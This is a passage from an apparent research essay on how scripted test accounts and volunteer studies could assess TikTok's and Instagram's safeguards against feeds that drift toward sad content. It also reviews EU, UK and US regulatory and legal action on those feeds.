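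A single-session study can detect only short-lived changes. A longer study could show volunteers a fixed feed every evening for two weeks and ask them to rate their mood before each session. Researchers could then compare how each person watched on good and bad evenings. The feed would ignore volunteers' earlier choices, so if they lingered more when they arrived feeling low, the platform's estimate of them couldn't be the reason.

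Both versions should begin with adults who aren't in a crisis, who have support available and can stop at any point, though their results might not apply to teenagers. Researchers should report how much people differ as well as the average effect. If low mood made a third of the volunteers linger on sad videos and another third avoid them, the average effect could be close to zero, even though the mood loop could make the first group's feeds worse.

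## What scripted accounts can show about remedies

TikTok and Instagram offer several safeguards that could keep a feed from filling with sad videos. Some change the system's estimate of the viewer's interests or limit its effect on the feed, while others ask the viewer to stop, rest or seek help. Scripts can test the first kind because they can follow the same watching rule with and without the safeguard. With enough accounts to allow for chance, any difference between the feeds comes from the safeguard. Testing a prompt to take a break requires people, since a script would ignore it.

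| Safeguard | What it does | What a script can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal (TikTok) | Spaces out videos on the same sensitive theme | How many sad videos arrive, and how close together |
| Teen accounts (Instagram) | Limit sensitive recommendations to under-18s | The gap between a teen and an adult account with the same history |
| "Not Interested" and keyword filters | Let the user reject creators, sounds or words | How far the sad share falls |
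| Refresh (TikTok) and reset (Instagram) | Clear the learned recommendations | How quickly drift returns |
| Unprofiled feed (EU) | Chooses videos without using the user's history | Whether the watching rule still affects the feed |
| Screen-time limits, break prompts, helpline links | Encourage the viewer to stop or find support | Whether they appear |

### Limits on what the system recommends

TikTok said in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) that it was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos about subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. One such video may be fine, it reasoned, but several could be "problematic if viewed in clusters". It was also working to detect feeds made up mostly of a few permitted but potentially harmful subjects, such as loneliness. These are different goals, because a feed that alternates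 sad videos with football has no clusters, but half of its videos are still sad.

TikTok later made a firmer claim in its 2024 risk assessment, which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to produce every year. In a passage Amnesty International quotes, TikTok said its measures aimed to prevent "the display of concentrated content" on topics including sadness and hopelessness. Yet in Amnesty's 2025 test, within 20 minutes, up to half of the videos on French teen accounts were sad, and Amnesty found no sign that TikTok was interrupting the sad videos.

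Whether that contradicts TikTok depends on what "concentrated" means. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the 2025 assessment doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". If TikTok allows every second video to be sad, the French feeds complied, but few parents would call that prevention. TikTok could fairly reply that the feeds would have been even sadder without dispersal. Outside researchers can't check this because they can't turn dispersal off for any account.

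Researchers could use scripted accounts to look for signs of a rule that keeps sad videos apart. Suppose 100 of 200 videos in a feed are sad. In a random order, about 50 of them would directly follow another sad video (100 × 99/200). The rule would reduce that number to almost zero without changing the total number of sad videos. Amnesty's 2023 software recorded every video TikTok sent, so researchers may be able to make this count from existing data.

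A limit on the total share of sad videos would produce a different pattern. If TikTok capped sad videos at 20% in the invented model, a script that played every sad video twice would reach the cap at the second update, when its feed would otherwise be 28.2% sad. The viewer with a mild preference would still be below the cap after ten updates, at 17%. If scripts with different strong rules all levelled off at the same share, that would suggest a cap, whereas different shares would more likely mean that the system had learned each account's habits.

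TikTok has run a more powerful test. According to Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, TikTok assigned about 15 million users to a control group that kept the default algorithm without the new protection. Because real users' moods can change, the comparison would include any effect of the feedback between mood and feed. Two US senators accused the company of withholding a safety measure to see whether protecting users would hurt its finances. TikTok had announced the test, which needed a comparison group, but it hadn't told the public that millions of users would go without the protection.

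One of them was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide a month after TikTok placed him in the group. According to the internal document that Bloomberg reported, he watched 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, about 540 a day, and 73% of them had themes such as sadness, depression and personal struggles. His case shows that a real teenager's feed can become as concentrated as a scripted account's. It can't show how typical his feed was, whether dispersal would have changed it, or whether it contributed to his death. If TikTok released the average share of sad videos in both groups, outsiders could directly measure what dispersal does for real users.

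Instagram limits sensitive recommendations on teen accounts. The Molly Rose Foundation found that 97% of the Reels recommended to its teenage account were potentially harmful, but it had no adult account for comparison. Researchers could test the limits by replaying the same history of sad videos on accounts listed as 15 and 25 and comparing the recommendations. Meta aims its limits mainly at self-harm and suicide content, so reviewers should count those videos separately from videos that are only sad.

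### Telling the system to stop

In a 2021 announcement, TikTok described "Not Interested" as a way to skip future videos from the same creator or with the same sound. That would do little against sad videos, which come from many creators and use many sounds. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the button also reduces videos on a whole topic, with five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

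In each run, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, playing those on the topic in full and skipping the rest. The researchers copied its feed history to four new accounts. For the next 200 videos, two of these accounts skipped everything, while the other two played each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". For the last 200 videos, one account from each pair started watching videos on the topic again.

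Both skipping and the button reduced the topic's share of the feed. Northeastern University (2026) reports that the button reduced it more than skipping in ten of 15 runs (three of five for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for sports betting). If the two methods worked equally well and luck decided each run, the button would still win at least ten about 15% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the button works better. The size of each difference matters more.

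The test may also understate the button's effect, because the accounts played each video before rejecting it, and playing a video is itself a signal of interest. A user who pressed the button in the first second might get a better result, but the button may be hard to find because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

Many feeds filled with the topic again after the accounts resumed watching it, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse". TikTok could reasonably say that a feed should respond to renewed interest. A topic that returned faster than it first arrived would be more worrying, because that would suggest TikTok had kept its old estimate of the account's interest despite the rejections. The experiment can't show whether this happened because it compared accounts that resumed watching with accounts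 that kept rejecting the topic. Researchers would also need new accounts that started watching the topic for the first time.

Dana, the imagined teenager, might reject sad videos all week, then linger on a few during one bad evening and undo much of the effect. The published test didn't measure how likely this is, and it didn't include sad videos, which may be harder to remove.

TikTok's keyword filters leave out videos that use words or hashtags the user has entered. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, cite TikTok's figure of 2,619,937 EU users who had filtered words or hashtags as of March 2025. That is less than 3% of TikTok's monthly users in the EU, who number well over 100 million. Chapman and Steinberg point out that the figure doesn't measure whether the filters work.

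As a rough estimate from Amnesty's 2023 sample, a teenager who filtered out all 150 listed mental-health terms would still have been shown about half of the potentially harmful videos and would have lost some harmless ones. The filter might do better in practice, because she couldn't linger on blocked videos and the system's estimate of her interest in them might fall. A script could measure this effect by replaying the same history to accounts with and without the filter, then letting both run on live feeds.

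Many young people seem to find such content hard to avoid. In a poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 that Amnesty commissioned in France, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five young people said they had succeeded. Almost half of those polled, and 64% of 13- to 15-year-olds, didn't know that platforms personalise what they show. Teenagers who don't know that their behaviour shapes their feed have little reason to look for a button to correct it.

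### Starting the feed again

TikTok's refresh function clears the recommendations the system has learned. Grover and Wang, who announced it for TikTok, said it shows the user a feed "as if they just signed up", which then adapts to new interactions. Refreshing leaves existing settings and follows in place. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) dates the function to March 2023 and credits its own campaign for it. Instagram introduced a similar reset in 2024 for Reels, the Explore page and the main feed.

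No published test with numbers appears to exist for either function. One would be fairly easy to run, because TikTok's description implies specifically that a refreshed account should receive the same mix of videos as a new one. Researchers could give ten accounts the same history of watching sad videos, refresh five of them, and compare each account's next 200 recommendations with those of five new accounts. Some of the scripts should follow creators who post sad videos. Otherwise the test would overstate how thorough the refresh is for users whose follows survive it.

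At best, a refresh returns the account to its starting point. In the table, each viewer from the invented model refreshes the feed after ten updates, which resets the sad share to 5%. But the last viewer's mood hasn't yet recovered.

| Viewer | Sad share before the refresh | Three updates after first joining | Three updates after the refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference, mood fixed | 17.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
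| Strong preference, mood fixed | 93.0% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| No preference, mood responds | 33.7% | 6.4% | 17.2% |

The viewers with fixed moods drift exactly as they did the first time. The viewer whose mood responds drifts much faster, because she is already low when the new feed begins. At first she plays sad videos for about four times as long as other videos, and she passes her old share of 33.7% at the sixth update instead of the tenth. A scripted account has no mood, so it would not show this effect. The effect depends on the assumption that low mood makes people linger on sad videos, for which the evidence is thin. If the assumption holds, a refresh would help her more after her mood has lifted.

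### A feed without the estimate

The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. On TikTok, a user in the EU can switch to a feed of popular videos from her area and around the world. Her viewing shouldn't change what that feed shows next, so neither loop can operate there.

Scripted accounts can directly test whether turning off personalisation stops a feed from responding to what an account watches. Researchers would turn it off on several accounts that replay sad videos and several that skip them. If the setting works, feeds should differ no more between the two groups than within each group. Comparing a single pair of accounts wouldn't be enough, because even identical accounts receive very different feeds. An unprofiled feed could still contain sad videos, but their share shouldn't rise because the account watches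 them.

It could also help with research on mood. Volunteers in the EU could use it on their own phones while recording how they feel. If they lingered longer on sad videos when they felt low, the system's estimate couldn't be the cause. But the researchers couldn't choose how much sad content appeared, so they would learn little about feeds that have drifted far toward sad content.

The European Commission's proposal to reduce the influence of watch time is a less complete change. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, it could go as far as disabling viewing time as a recommendation signal. If TikTok did this, feeds like those in the *Wall Street Journal*'s and Amnesty's audits should stop drifting, because the scripts expressed interest only through watching. The feeds of people who like sad videos, as Hugo did when he was unwell, might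 still drift because liking would still send TikTok a signal. For a fair audit, researchers would need to redesign their scripts to include accounts that like, search and follow.

### Limits and prompts for the viewer

TikTok has a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers and offers reminders to take breaks or sleep. Documents from US lawsuits give some idea of how people use these tools. Chapman and Steinberg took most of the figures from reports by the plaintiffs' experts, and the companies say they haven't had a full opportunity to present their own evidence.

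Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77% to 91% of users had the daily limit reminder, which is on by default. Only about 1.5% used screen-time breaks, which they had to turn on themselves. In TikTok's own tests, its screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. In one undated internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that suggest taking a break. None of these figures measures whether the tools improved anyone's mood.

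Scripted accounts provide some evidence about daily time limits that viewers obey. Amnesty's 2023 accounts stayed within the 60-minute limit each day, yet many of their feeds still drifted toward sad content. Sophie, a French mother, told Amnesty that her daughter used TikTok for no more than 15 minutes a day until she quit in early 2025, and still received videos the family considered harmful. A time limit reduces how many sad videos a teenager sees each day, but it doesn't stop the recommendation system from learning from the ones she watches.

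A break might weaken the mood loop by giving the user's mood time to recover. Researchers could test this by randomly giving volunteers a prompt to take a break, a forced pause or neither, then recording their mood and what they watched when they returned. A script can check whether a helpline link appears after a worrying search, but only a study with people can show whether anyone follows it or feels better afterwards.

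Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million and introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers. The effect of the limits will depend on how easily teenagers can override them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises TikTok's existing time-management tools as easy to dismiss.

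### What regulators and courts have used

The European Commission opened its DSA case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings on addictive design in February, on the protection of minors in July, and on harmful "rabbit holes" in November. The rabbit-hole findings, set out in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November), cover both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its efforts to reduce it. The Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok's diversification measures don't sufficiently reduce how often users see similar videos.

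These findings are the latest step in the case. TikTok can inspect the Commission's files and respond, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok disputes the findings, and a spokesperson said in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* that the company has a strong record of protecting users and gives them "direct and intuitive control". Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that one of TikTok's controls has some effect, at least while people keep using it.

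It is unclear how much the Commission has relied on test accounts. The evidence it listed for the February findings included TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, scientific research and expert interviews, but no test accounts. Amnesty asked the Commission to consider its 2025 results. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, written from Amnesty's side, Dittmer (2026) says the November findings closely echo Amnesty's two studies, but this doesn't establish that officials used them. The Commission had access to TikTok's internal data, so it may not have needed outside accounts to see how the feed behaves.

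Scripted accounts could still help check TikTok's claims. TikTok rates the remaining risk from online engagement as "Medium", partly based on how many videos it removed for breaking rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersal applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. Scripted accounts could measure how many permitted sad videos appear in a row. The Commission has suggested that TikTok test its algorithm regularly.

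Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, has codes that require platforms to let children give negative feedback on recommendations. The Molly Rose Foundation complains that TikTok and Instagram responded by adding a button for positive feedback as well. The Act also allows Ofcom to require a company to test its systems while officials watch remotely. Such a test could be more informative than an outside audit because the company could turn a safeguard off for some of the accounts. Ofcom doesn't appear to have published a test of this kind for sad content, or an audit using its own accounts.

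Test accounts play a small role in the US cases. Kentucky's lawsuit cites tests by TikTok employees of how quickly a feed turned negative. New Mexico's 2023 case against Meta drew on decoy accounts posing as children, but the investigators were mainly looking for sexual exploitation, not drift toward sad videos. Chapman and Steinberg found that the documents released in US litigation had so far revealed little about recommender systems compared with screen time and notifications.

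A replay would suit a court case because the opposing side's expert could run the same viewing history and check the result. But Mosnar and colleagues found that TikTok's behaviour had changed significantly within three years of the audits they repeated, and the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach its findings on rabbit holes. An audit from the month the case opened might no longer describe the feed TikTok has to defend, unless the company had kept a working copy of the earlier system.
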